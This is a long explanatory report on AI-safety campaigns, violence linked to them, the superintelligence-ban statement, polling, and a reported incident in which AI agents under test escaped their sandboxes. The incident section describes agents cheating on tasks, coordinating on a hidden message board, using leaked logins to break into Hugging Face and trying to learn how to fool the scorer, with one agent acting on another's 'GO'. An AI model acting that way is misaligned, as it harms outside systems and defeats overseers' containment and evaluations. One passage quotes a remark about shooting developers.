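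An acquittal would have been just as weak as evidence of OpenAI's guilt. Jurors might have concluded that Kaufmyn's fear of the company was reasonable without deciding that it was correct, let alone that Altman had attempted murder. OpenAI was not a defendant, had no chance to call witnesses, and did not respond when KQED asked for comment.

### The threat of November 2025

In December 2024, Weiss-Blatt asked whether Stop AI was "creating the next Unabomber", referring to the American who killed three people with bombs in a campaign against modern technology. Less than a year later, one of Stop AI's founders gave her reason to ask again.

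In November 2025 Kirchner assaulted Hall, who had refused to give him access to the group's money. Stop AI said that Kirchner had also renounced nonviolence, and that Hall feared he might get a weapon and use it on employees of AI companies. The group kept him from the funds, expelled him and told the police. On the morning of 21 November, members found his West Oakland home unlocked. He was gone, but his phone and laptop were still there. The members warned security staff at the major AI companies.

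Callers told police that Kirchner had threatened to go to OpenAI's San Francisco offices and "murder people". OpenAI locked down the offices and told employees to take off their badges when they left and avoid clothes with the company's logo. Kirchner missed a court hearing over the blockades the same day, and the judge issued a warrant for his arrest. Nobody in Stop AI had seen him again by the time Kaufmyn's trial opened in 2026. She used the group's livestream to ask him to get in touch.

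No attack on OpenAI followed. Kirchner's assault on Hall began as a quarrel over money, and the police heard about the threat from other people. But for over a year he had talked as if ordinary consequences no longer mattered. In October 2024 he said a criminal record was unimportant "if we're going to be dead here pretty soon". After he disappeared, the podcast's host, John Sherman, removed the episode and publicly begged him not to use violence, which Sherman said "would fail miserably".

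### The attack on Altman's home

On 10 April 2026 someone tried to firebomb Altman's house in San Francisco. Police suspected Daniel Moreno-Gama, 20, who allegedly also went to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to smash the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down.

PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned the attack and said that Moreno-Gama had never been a member, but he had used both groups' public forums. PauseAI said that he had joined its Discord server two years earlier and posted 34 messages, none containing an explicit call to violence. In one, from December 2025, he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Elmore said that the server was open to anyone in the world and separate from the channels PauseAI US used to organise, and that Moreno-Gama had never taken on an official role.

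Stop AI said he had introduced himself on its forum several months before the attack and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" Someone told him firmly that it would, and he stopped posting.

The denials seem accurate, and they rebut the suggestion that either group recruited or directed him, but Weiss-Blatt is making a different accusation. She thinks apocalyptic language can radicalise "young, anxious followers, looking for purpose" even when nobody calls for violence, and people can read it without belonging to either group. She told Goldman that people who spread "AI panic" should not expect to escape responsibility for its consequences indefinitely.

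### Does the language invite violence?

Weiss-Blatt argues that campaigners are to blame if they knowingly spread a message that may move someone to do a terrible thing, even if nobody asked for it. The campaigns make the same kind of argument against AI developers, saying a company is to blame if it knowingly builds systems that may do terrible things without being instructed to. Campaigners who accept that argument about developers cannot dismiss Weiss-Blatt's simply by saying that Moreno-Gama acted alone.

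There are still important differences. A person who throws a firebomb is morally responsible for it in a way that a language model probably is not, and the harm depends on his choice as well as the speaker's words. Campaigners also took precautions. PauseAI vets its volunteers and forbids its members even to joke about violence, and Stop AI reported its own co-founder to the police. People also have to be able to warn of a danger they have good grounds to believe in. If extinction is a serious possibility, the risk that one listener will react violently is no reason for everyone to keep quiet.

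Mauro Lubrano, a lecturer at the University of Bath who wrote a book on anti-technology extremism, objected to lumping people who want to destroy technology by force together with those who want regulation or a pause. He considered it wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of campaign groups, and thought that ignoring their concerns could make matters worse. He said the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in the nineteenth century, objected to how employers introduced machinery and "eventually turned to violence" after nobody listened.

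Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, thought the attack made nonviolent organising more important, because organising would "give people something other than violence to do". The group's history provides some evidence for and against this. Kirchner had years of nonviolent protest available to him and abandoned it anyway, but the other members saw the danger and reported him, which they could do only because he belonged to a group.

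Two cases cannot show how often frightening language leads to violence. Research on radicalisation has long found that most people with extreme beliefs never act on them, so the beliefs alone predict violence poorly. The language could still do harm, because a very large audience may include a few people whom it pushes to violence. Weiss-Blatt supports her warning with essays about apocalyptic movements and with Kirchner's own words. His words show how he justified himself, but not whether he would have been peaceful without the rhetoric. Moreno-Gama's question about violence suggests that he already had the idea in mind when he reached Stop AI's forum, but it doesn't indicate where he got it.

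Her criticism is much more persuasive against some statements than others. A warning that AI might cause extinction leaves open what to do about it. But most people think it right to use force against a murderer when nothing else will stop him, so telling them that particular people are attempting to murder their families suggests using force, even though Stop AI's commitment to nonviolence rules it out. The group could instead accuse OpenAI of recklessly endangering everyone, which fits its evidence better, and it would lose little except a more striking headline.

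In September 2024 Reichstadter wrote that if people treated AGI developers with precaution proportional to the danger, "many would have a bullet put through their head". This is an argument for killing developers, though it can also be read as a bitter remark about how little the public cares. After the attack on Altman's home, Stop AI said that it had removed both of its founders in 2025 and that its current leaders were deeply committed to nonviolence. Yet when Kaufmyn's trial opened, Reichstadter spoke at the group's press conference, and Gazetteer SF described him as currently affiliated with the group.

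## The 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published its one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is both broad scientific consensus that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". This demand is nearly as drastic as Stop AI's, but a far wider range of people supported it.

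FLI's press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), is now dated 27 March 2026, but the campaign began five months earlier. Bloomberg published *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) on the day of the launch.

### What would end the ban

Unlike the six-month pause proposed in 2023, this ban would stay in place until those who wanted to build superintelligence showed that both conditions held.

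FLI's safety condition requires a broad consensus that superintelligence "will be done" safely. The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction* misquoted this as a consensus that it "can be developed" safely. Taken literally, FLI's wording is stricter because it covers how the builders would behave as well as what science has learned: a scientist might know of a safe method but doubt that a hurried company would use it. FLI did not explain whose agreement counts, how broad it must be or who would announce it. The condition is still less strict than Kirchner's demand at Stop AI for proof that AI would stay safe forever, because a broad consensus leaves room for some dissent and some remaining risk.

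Public buy-in is a separate requirement, so even if every scientist agreed that superintelligence was safe, it would remain illegal as long as people did not want it, perhaps because they would lose their jobs. FLI had made a similar point in 2023, when it objected to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders". The statement does not say which country's public it means or how to measure support. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who signed it, wrote about it in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. One reader of the post asked whether any technology, from fire to the mobile phone, had ever met both conditions, and suspected that they were an excuse to hold AI back more or less forever.

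The companies could also try to win the public over. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, recalled colleagues saying that they needed to "sell the public on AGI", or people would be angry and stop them building it. This is one man's recollection, but it suggests why FLI would want scientific agreement as well, since an advertising campaign can sway the public more easily than it can sway scientists.

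### An accusation outside the sentence

FLI named no company in the statement and did not specify who should impose or enforce the ban, or whether it wanted national laws, a treaty or both. In 2023, it had asked the laboratories to act first and governments to step in only if the laboratories did not.

In a short paragraph of context above the sentence, FLI wrote that many leading AI companies have the "stated goal" of building superintelligence within a decade, and that this has raised concerns ranging from economic obsolescence to human extinction. The evidence FLI used in 2023 mostly showed that executives were worried, whereas a stated goal shows what a company intends. A company that announces that goal could not later claim to have built superintelligence by accident. But it can intend to build superintelligence without intending to build it unsafely. To accuse it of recklessness, FLI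 also needed to argue that it would not wait until superintelligence was safe.

FLI made that argument in its publicity. Its press release said technology companies were pursuing a potentially dangerous technology "without guardrails, oversight, or broad public consent". Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, complained that nobody developing these systems "has been asking humanity if this is OK". *Sign the Statement on Superintelligence*, a page of ready-made posts for supporters to share, called the development "reckless". The most serious charge came in FLI's summary of its opinion poll, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), which said that many of the companies "actively hamper" efforts to create meaningful guardrails. If that is true, they cannot easily blame the race for their conduct, but the summary gives no example.

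Some signatories added their own complaints. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt accused the companies of wanting AI to "groom our kids" and to make "zillions of dollars serving ads", which are separate concerns from losing control of a superintelligence. Jon Wolfsthal, a former official of the US National Security Council, said that before anyone unleashes such a system, developers "and their funders" must know that it cannot escape. Stuart Russell pointed out that the developers themselves believed there was a significant chance of extinction.

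Leaving blame out of the sentence probably helped FLI attract so many kinds of supporters. People can want a ban whether they think the companies are greedy or trapped in a race.

### Who signed

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio headed a list of signatories from across the political spectrum. It included Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Prince Harry and Meghan signed, as did the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore, and Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI. Another signatory was Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who had chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

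The Daily Beast counted more than 2,000 signatories on the first day, and by that evening the Future of Life Institute (FLI) reported more than 15,000. Around the end of October the statement had almost 65,000, according to FLI's newsletter *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, whose headline rounded the figure up. By July 2026 the total was 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. That is more than twice as many as signed the 2023 letter, but roughly nine-tenths of the statement's signatories had signed within about ten days.

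FLI reported that researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed, but did not say how many. *Coalition Calls for Ban on Superintelligent AI Development Amid Safety Fears*, a news report on the launch, noted that senior leaders of the major laboratories were not among the signatories. FLI listed two executives of AI companies, Emad Mostaque and Peng Zhang, but neither runs OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

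The chief executives of those three companies had all signed the 2023 statement about extinction. A person can consistently call a risk a global priority and refuse to support a ban if they think the ban would not work. But the competitor argument is a poor reason to refuse, because a ban that worked would stop competitors too.

### FLI's poll

FLI released an opinion poll with the statement to show that the public did not support developing superintelligence. Bryson Gillette's report on the poll, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), covers 2,000 American adults who answered online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points.

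Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI" as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks. They read that Meta and OpenAI had said they intended to build it, and that many researchers thought it might arrive within months or even weeks of AI that matched human experts. They also read that proponents expected enormous benefits and critics warned of extreme risks. Bryson Gillette then asked about particular benefits and risks, including extinction. Its report lists the question of whether to develop superhuman AI near the end. If the interviews followed the same order, respondents had been thinking about extinction shortly before they answered that question.

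Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* breaks down FLI's figure of 64 per cent. Thirty per cent of respondents thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and 34 per cent would allow it only after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe. Another 16 per cent supported development under current conditions, and Bryson Gillette classed a further 16 per cent as ambiguous. Transformer's publisher receives donations from FLI.

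The press release described all 64 per cent as wanting to wait for scientific agreement, but nearly half of them did not want superhuman AI at all. "Strong public buy-in" might still be achievable. If scientists satisfied everyone who wanted confirmation of safety, support would reach about 50 per cent, or 66 per cent with the ambiguous group included.

FLI read even more into its other headline figure, that only 5 per cent wanted companies to develop superhuman AI "as quickly as possible". It presented them as the only supporters of the status quo, and Tegmark told the press that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". But his 95 per cent includes people who were unsure and roughly 11 per cent who would leave development to normal business processes, which is arguably a fair description of the status quo. Support for free development was also higher when Bryson Gillette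 asked people to rate each approach separately. Among those who scored lowest on a quiz about AI, 39 per cent supported "unrestricted development". That group was 15 per cent of the sample, so its supporters of unrestricted development alone made up about 6 per cent of all respondents.

FLI also stressed that people who knew more about AI were more cautious. In the group that scored highest on the quiz, 72 per cent opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions, compared with 49 per cent in the lowest group. But to score well, respondents had to know that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, and knowing this may well make people more worried. Respondents who described themselves as advanced or expert users were more favourable to development than average.

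### How the answer changes with the question

Later polls by other organisations also show that Americans are uneasy about AI, but the share who want to stop anything varies widely. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,007 likely voters. Common Dreams reported that Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters in September about a proposal in Congress. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, gave respondents a choice of four policies for AI companies.

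| Poll | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Should companies hold off building smarter-than-human AI until they can show it can be controlled? | 82% agree |
| Data for Progress, September 2026, in Common Dreams | Support or oppose pausing advanced AI until new rules exist and banning superintelligence? | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| Bryson Gillette, for FLI, autumn 2025 | How should superhuman AI be developed, if at all? | 30% never, 34% only once confirmed safe |
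| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Which of four options comes closest to your view of what companies should do? | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |

The top figure comes from asking people whether they agree with a reasonable-sounding statement, which people tend to do. Data for Progress asked about two measures together, so its result does not show which one attracted supporters. Quinnipiac included slowing down as a milder option, and more people chose it than chose stopping. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports the same preference.

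However, Quinnipiac's 30 per cent does not refute FLI. Quinnipiac asked about "powerful AI systems", which might include the next ordinary product, and a person can want to slow those down and also ban superintelligence. FLI can fairly claim majority support for delaying superintelligence until it is safe, but not for the immediate halt to frontier training that PauseAI wants.

Other pollsters asked only about speed. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults in late September, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Sixty-four per cent thought AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent too slowly. The match with FLI's 64 per cent is a coincidence. YouGov (2026) had found almost the same share, 65 per cent, at the start of June. Among Republicans, however, 66 per cent told YouGov that AI was advancing too quickly, but only 54 per cent told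 AP-NORC so. Opinion may have shifted over the summer, or the pollsters' methods may explain the gap.

The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 53 per cent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, while 34 per cent expected more good than harm. But people can dislike AI without supporting a ban. The rivalry with China does not seem to change many minds. *Fox News Poll* (Balara, 2025) reported in December 2025 that 8 in 10 voters favoured careful development, while 2 in 10 preferred to move fast to stay ahead of countries such as China.

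None of these questions was about who is to blame for the danger. Quinnipiac came closest, finding that 52 per cent of Americans worried more about people using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent worried more about autonomous AI agents doing so. But those people might be terrorists, governments or the companies themselves, and someone who fears the agents may still blame the company that built them. Quinnipiac also found that 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, but people can distrust someone who has not yet done anything wrong. Gallup asked who should write the safety rules, and 54 per cent chose the government, 53 per cent companies working together and 16 per cent each company for itself. Those answers are about who has a duty to act, not who is to blame. The polls did not test whether people agree with the campaigns' charge that the companies are knowingly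 gambling with people's lives.

### Where does superintelligence begin?

The most detailed criticism came from Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. He debated Tegmark in Shapira's podcast episode *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*.

Ball objected that a ban would require a legal definition of superintelligence, which would probably cover many useful systems. He imagined an AI that had solved the open problems in mathematics, wrote better code than anyone and sped up AI research. He expected such a system by about 2030 and did not think it would necessarily be dangerous.

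FLI's definition may not cover Ball's system, because it requires AI to outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, including persuasion and political strategy. The press release requires this only for "most" tasks, which might cover it. Both definitions describe a finished system, which is a bigger problem because a ban on development has to stop someone before the system exists. Officials would therefore need a proxy, such as the limits on computing power in MIRI's draft treaty. Any proxy strict enough to be safe would also stop some harmless projects.

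In a comment on a copy of Zvi's post, one signatory argued that FLI's ban should begin at AGI rather than at superintelligence, because anyone with a truly human-level system could make it superhuman by adding hardware. Another reader replied that too few people agreed with that yet, and that the statement was meant to establish a more modest point.

Tegmark replied to Ball that the law does not need to define superintelligence. It could instead list outcomes that society will not accept, such as helping terrorists make biological weapons or overthrowing the government, and require companies to show independent experts that their systems would not cause them. He compared this to nuclear power, where he said a company must calculate that a meltdown is less likely than once in 10,000 years before it can start building.

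This answer is workable, but it differs from what FLI published. Ball pointed out that Tegmark was now proposing a licensing system instead of a ban. Under Tegmark's scheme, a panel of experts could approve an AI system without broad scientific consensus or public buy-in. The signatories had disagreed from the start about whether the proposal was a ban. In the same press release, Tegmark said that experts wanted to "ban" superintelligence, while Russell wrote that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures.

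### Who would do the research?

Ball also argued that the conditions were self-defeating. He said scientists cannot find out whether superintelligence is safe just by thinking about it, so someone would have to build large parts of it in a controlled setting. Under a ban, only an officially approved group could do so. That group would have a monopoly, perhaps as "a global governmental cartel", which might be dangerous too.

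Ball told critics that if FLI had written "we shouldn't do this ever", he would have kept quiet. Kokotajlo was surprised, because he assumed that FLI had added the conditions to please people like Ball. But Ball's position makes sense, because a conditional ban needs inspectors, as a permanent ban does, and also needs somebody to do the research that might end it.

How much this matters depends on whether researchers can learn enough from weaker systems. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that methods tested on weak systems will work on the first one strong enough to kill everyone. If they are right, the experiments the ban allows could never justify a consensus, and scientists would have to rely on theory or build superintelligence itself. If Collier is right that AI is likely to improve gradually, researchers could learn much from permitted systems, and the world would have less need for a cartel.

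The blogger Scott Alexander defended signing without a plan, arguing that people can first establish that they care about something and work out the details later. He asked why even the policy Ball feared would be worse than doing nothing. Tegmark gave the example of child labour, which campaigners wanted to ban before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that a ban on child labour is far easier to carry out. He has a point, since an inspector can recognise a child in a factory much more easily than a future superintelligence in a data centre. But the comparison is still a valid answer to the complaint that nobody should sign before the law is drafted.

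### Suing the companies instead

Ball preferred to hold companies responsible after they cause harm. He thought they should be free to release new technology unless they acted with "reckless disregard or gross negligence", in which case victims could sue.

Tegmark asked, "Who do they pay if we're all extinct?" Ball conceded that lawsuits would not help in that case, or in any disaster that would cost more than the company is worth. He agreed that such risks can justify other laws. But he had seen no persuasive explanation of how AI would cause extinction, and for nearer-term dangers he favoured narrow controls, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. He also suspected that no major developer would release a model that might overthrow the US government.

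That last assurance depends on trusting the companies, and it is about releasing models, whereas FLI wanted to prevent their development. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026, so a developer that is careful about what it releases can still lose control of what it is testing.

### Rivals who ignore the ban

Other critics thought a ban would help the wrong people. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* predicts that China would gain a monopoly on superintelligence if the West held back, and that North Korea, Iran or criminal gangs might build it in secret. The fear about gangs is hard to believe while a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but the one about China is more serious.

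The objection about China points in the opposite direction from Ball's worry about a cartel. A ban that bound only democracies would leave China free to continue, while a ban strong enough to bind China would need a powerful international body to enforce it. FLI left itself open to both objections by not mentioning enforcement. Tristan Harris, a technology critic who signed, answered the objection about China by arguing that neither country "wins" if it builds something it cannot control. He added that Xi Jinping had personally asked for an agreement with President Biden to keep AI out of nuclear command systems. That is some evidence that the two governments can make deals about AI, though giving up superintelligence would be a much larger sacrifice.

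The White House was unsympathetic from the beginning. Sriram Krishnan, one of its AI advisers, endorsed Ball's criticism and called the statement a "Stop AI" letter, although the proposed ban would leave ordinary AI development alone. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that Trump was still resisting a slowdown a year later because he feared that China would gain an advantage. It also reported that 67 per cent of Americans in the AP-NORC poll disapproved of how he was handling AI.

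## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face and the protests of company staff

In July 2026, nine months after FLI published its statement, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, giving campaigners a real incident to argue about. The tests measured how well OpenAI's models could find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to keep them off the internet and, in most cases, apart from one another, but the agents got round both restrictions.

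OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the break-in to May, when agents in training began leaving notes for one another in an internal service that supplied their software. They also found a way to reach the internet through it. On 4 July their activity crashed the service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the notes, and resumed the tests. By 8 July agents had set up a new message board, and two days later one of them found working logins for Hugging Face accounts exposed on the internet and shared them with the rest. The agents then ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July and disclosed its part in the attack two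 days later.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and that 700 joined the attack. Most of the agents had already got the answers they needed by cheating, and worried that the automatic scorer would detect it. Their most common reason for attacking Hugging Face was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check for this kind of cheating, so the attack gained them nothing.

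Some agents refused to take part, and one reasoned that the attack was "clearly unethical". Another hesitated until a fellow agent posted "GO", which it treated as permission. OpenAI still had power over the agents, because once its staff noticed what was happening, they could stop the tests and lock away the model that had done most of the damage. The incident was therefore not a loss of control in the campaigners' sense, but it did show that agents would try to work around oversight and could sometimes succeed.

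### What people at OpenAI decided

OpenAI wrote that its agents had taken "dangerous actions that no human directed". Nobody did tell them to attack Hugging Face, but people had made several decisions that led to the attack.

OpenAI had given the agents a test of 898 tasks, including 198 that its models had never solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and OpenAI had not trained them well enough to stop when a task was impossible. During earlier training, it had also rewarded some agents for answers they got by breaking the rules, which may have taught the model to cheat. It ran the tests without many of the safeguards it applies to its public products, partly to see what the models could do without them.

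Staff also missed chances to intervene. A team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May. Axios reported that on 27 June responders traced a security tool's alert to the message board, but the staff on call decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI wrote that the leaders who handled the crash a week later did not know about the message board. The company conceded in its technical report that the early signs "could have" prompted a faster response, and wrote in a blog post published the same day that they "should have" done so.

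These admissions support Nguyen and colleagues, who saw no evidence that the agents were beyond control. OpenAI later found that its usual product safeguards could make the model more than 100 times less likely to break into other systems during the test. It also calculated that its current monitoring system, which reads the reasoning that models write out before they act, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had improved that system using what it learned from this incident, so the system may still miss attacks unlike this one.

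The three outside investigators did not check any of this. They worked at OpenAI for a total of six days, according to beSpacific (2026), which reprinted the opening of their full report. They were unpaid, but their agreement with OpenAI limited them to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, and excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards. Nguyen and colleagues had warned about investigators who begin by asking why a model behaved as it did. That was almost the only question these investigators could ask, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's account of what its managers had done.

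### A warning shot, a rogue machine or a crime

In its post, OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. Theo Bearman, an outside researcher, had used the same phrase in July, according to Common Dreams. By using it, OpenAI counts itself among those warned, although its own agents did the damage. The rest of the post is franker than this phrase.

WeMove Europe, a campaign group, launched a petition in August about AI that had "gone rogue" and the billionaires behind it. "Rogue" suggests a machine beyond anyone's control, while "billionaires" blames the industry's owners. Neither description fits the evidence very well, because the decisions OpenAI has described were made by on-call staff, security leaders and the people who designed the training. Executives may deserve more blame than any of them if they underfunded safety work or rushed the tests, but their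 wealth is not evidence that they did.

WeMove also made claims about a Meta system. Axios reported that, in the weeks after the attack, Meta and Anthropic both said their models had hacked real-world systems during testing before release. Meta's admission provides a factual basis for including it in a complaint about AI companies, but does not show that its incident was nearly as serious as OpenAI's.

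On 14 November Stop AI marched with a list of AI "felonies" for which it wants companies prosecuted. This is a stronger accusation than attempted murder, because the break-in at Hugging Face actually happened, and a person who did the same thing could go to prison. But American law on computer hacking generally requires someone to have gained access intentionally and without permission. An AI agent is not a legal person, so a prosecutor would need to find a crime committed by the company or its staff. There is no sign that anyone at OpenAI wanted the agents to attack Hugging Face, and carelessness alone would probably not be enough for a hacking charge.

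### California's case that the attack was foreseeable

Two days after the march, California sued OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Attorney General Rob Bonta said at a press conference that he rejected any attempt to "pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*).

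The state and the company agree on much of what happened but describe the human part in it differently.

| Subject | OpenAI | California Attorney General |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards in the tests | It did not extend its product safeguards to all internal evaluations | It deliberately left out or removed protections |
| The sandbox | It had tested the sandbox, but agents combined several unknown flaws | The environment was "flawed and exploitable" |
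| Early signs | Staff saw some of them, but the leaders who responded in July did not understand their importance | OpenAI ignored or missed them |
| How OpenAI found out | Its own security alert led it to the attack | By its own account, it learned from Hugging Face |
| Underlying cause | Misaligned behaviour, missing safeguards and poor escalation of warnings | A culture that puts growth before safety |

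The two accounts conflict on how OpenAI found out about the break-in. According to OpenAI's published timeline, its own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July and the company then notified Hugging Face. But Hugging Face had announced the break-in on 16 July, so OpenAI could have known about it earlier. Internal messages should resolve the conflict if the case gets far enough for them to be disclosed.

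California's argument about foresight is consistent with its claim that OpenAI's models "do not behave predictably", because a company should guard against harm it can foresee even if it cannot predict who will be harmed. OpenAI could not have predicted in May that agents would attack Hugging Face. But by 8 July, agents had already escaped onto the internet and crashed an internal service, so it was quite foreseeable that they would escape again and do some damage outside. The charge is therefore much stronger against the decision to resume the tests than against the decision to begin them.

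The state accuses OpenAI of unfair competition, including misleading the public about its safeguards, and of creating a public nuisance. It can win on these grounds without proving that anyone intended the attack. It wants an injunction, compensation for those who lost money, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*. The state says in its complaint that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted each time as one violation, the penalty would be about $200,000 for each defendant, which is trivial for OpenAI. It would be much larger if the court counted every customer whom OpenAI misled. It is unclear how serious the 80 incidents were, and the state says OpenAI has refused to provide details.

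The public nuisance claim is closer to the campaigns' case than a negligence claim would be, because it lets the state ask a court to remove a continuing danger before anyone else is harmed. But California wants OpenAI to test its models safely and tell the truth about that testing, and in its complaint the state praises what AI could do for medicine and science. A victory for the state would not halt frontier training unless a court found that no safeguards were adequate.

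OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major laboratory has identified. That is a reasonable argument for industry-wide rules, but it weakens OpenAI's defence by confirming that the danger was widely known. Four days earlier, nonprofit groups had sued several developers together, including Anthropic and Meta, accusing them of knowingly building technology that poses catastrophic risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*.

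### The employees' petition

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, employees of the leading companies published a petition called *Pacing the Frontier*. It opens by saying that AI could bring a much better future but "that outcome is not guaranteed". The petition, reprinted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, adds that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that it is hard to predict how much this would speed up progress.

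Fortune reported that the signatories asked the American government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the aim as an international framework. The headline of Euronews' *The people building AI are asking governments to 'decelerate' the industry* (2026) went further than the petition. The employees wanted governments to be able to slow development if needed, whereas FLI had asked the companies in 2023 to stop at once. Someone who thinks development should continue at full speed for now could consistently sign the employees' text.

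*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces a list of signatories copied on the evening of publication. It has 1,134 names: 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta and a few from elsewhere. Nearly a quarter were anonymous. By 2 August the total had reached 1,324, according to Willison (2026). The signatories include Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a rival, Safe Superintelligence.

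OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the petition, so it was not a revolt against them. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape its language and told reporters that he had discussed the need to slow development with White House officials. The petition also puts little pressure on the companies, since its signatories acknowledge that no single laboratory can realistically slow down alone. An executive could readily sign it because it makes his company's restraint depend on action from Washington.

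OpenAI's conduct that summer weakens this excuse. After the break-in, it paused one stage of training on the latest models it intended to release. By 26 August some work was slowly resuming, but its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. OpenAI said the work on safeguards had caused significant costs and delays. A leading developer had stopped some of its most important training without waiting for its rivals, although Tegmark had said in 2023 that "no company can pause alone". This shows that a developer has some room to slow down alone, though a partial halt lasting weeks is far easier to survive than the six months FLI asked for in 2023, let alone the indefinite halt PauseAI wants.

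### Resignations and dismissals

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September after three years as a researcher and accused AI laboratories of "gambling with our lives". The Associated Press's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) reported that 100 million people had seen his posts. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, quoted his explanation: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." Many signatories of the 2023 letter had also blamed competition for cut corners, but Coxon did not accept it as a reason to stay.

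Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), but he stayed at the company.

David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned the next month. He wrote in The Atlantic that the company "has thrived by trial and error". Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reported his departure. Trial and error fairly describes how OpenAI handled the break-in, after which it fixed its sandboxes and rewrote its rules. The method works when a company survives its errors and can learn from them. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody would get the chance to learn from an error with superintelligence.

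OpenAI also fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They say the company punished them for speaking openly about safety, while OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's oversight bodies, the three write that they were not the source of a leak to the press and that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during its investigation. Wang had coined the term "pacing", which became popular through the petition OpenAI endorsed in July.

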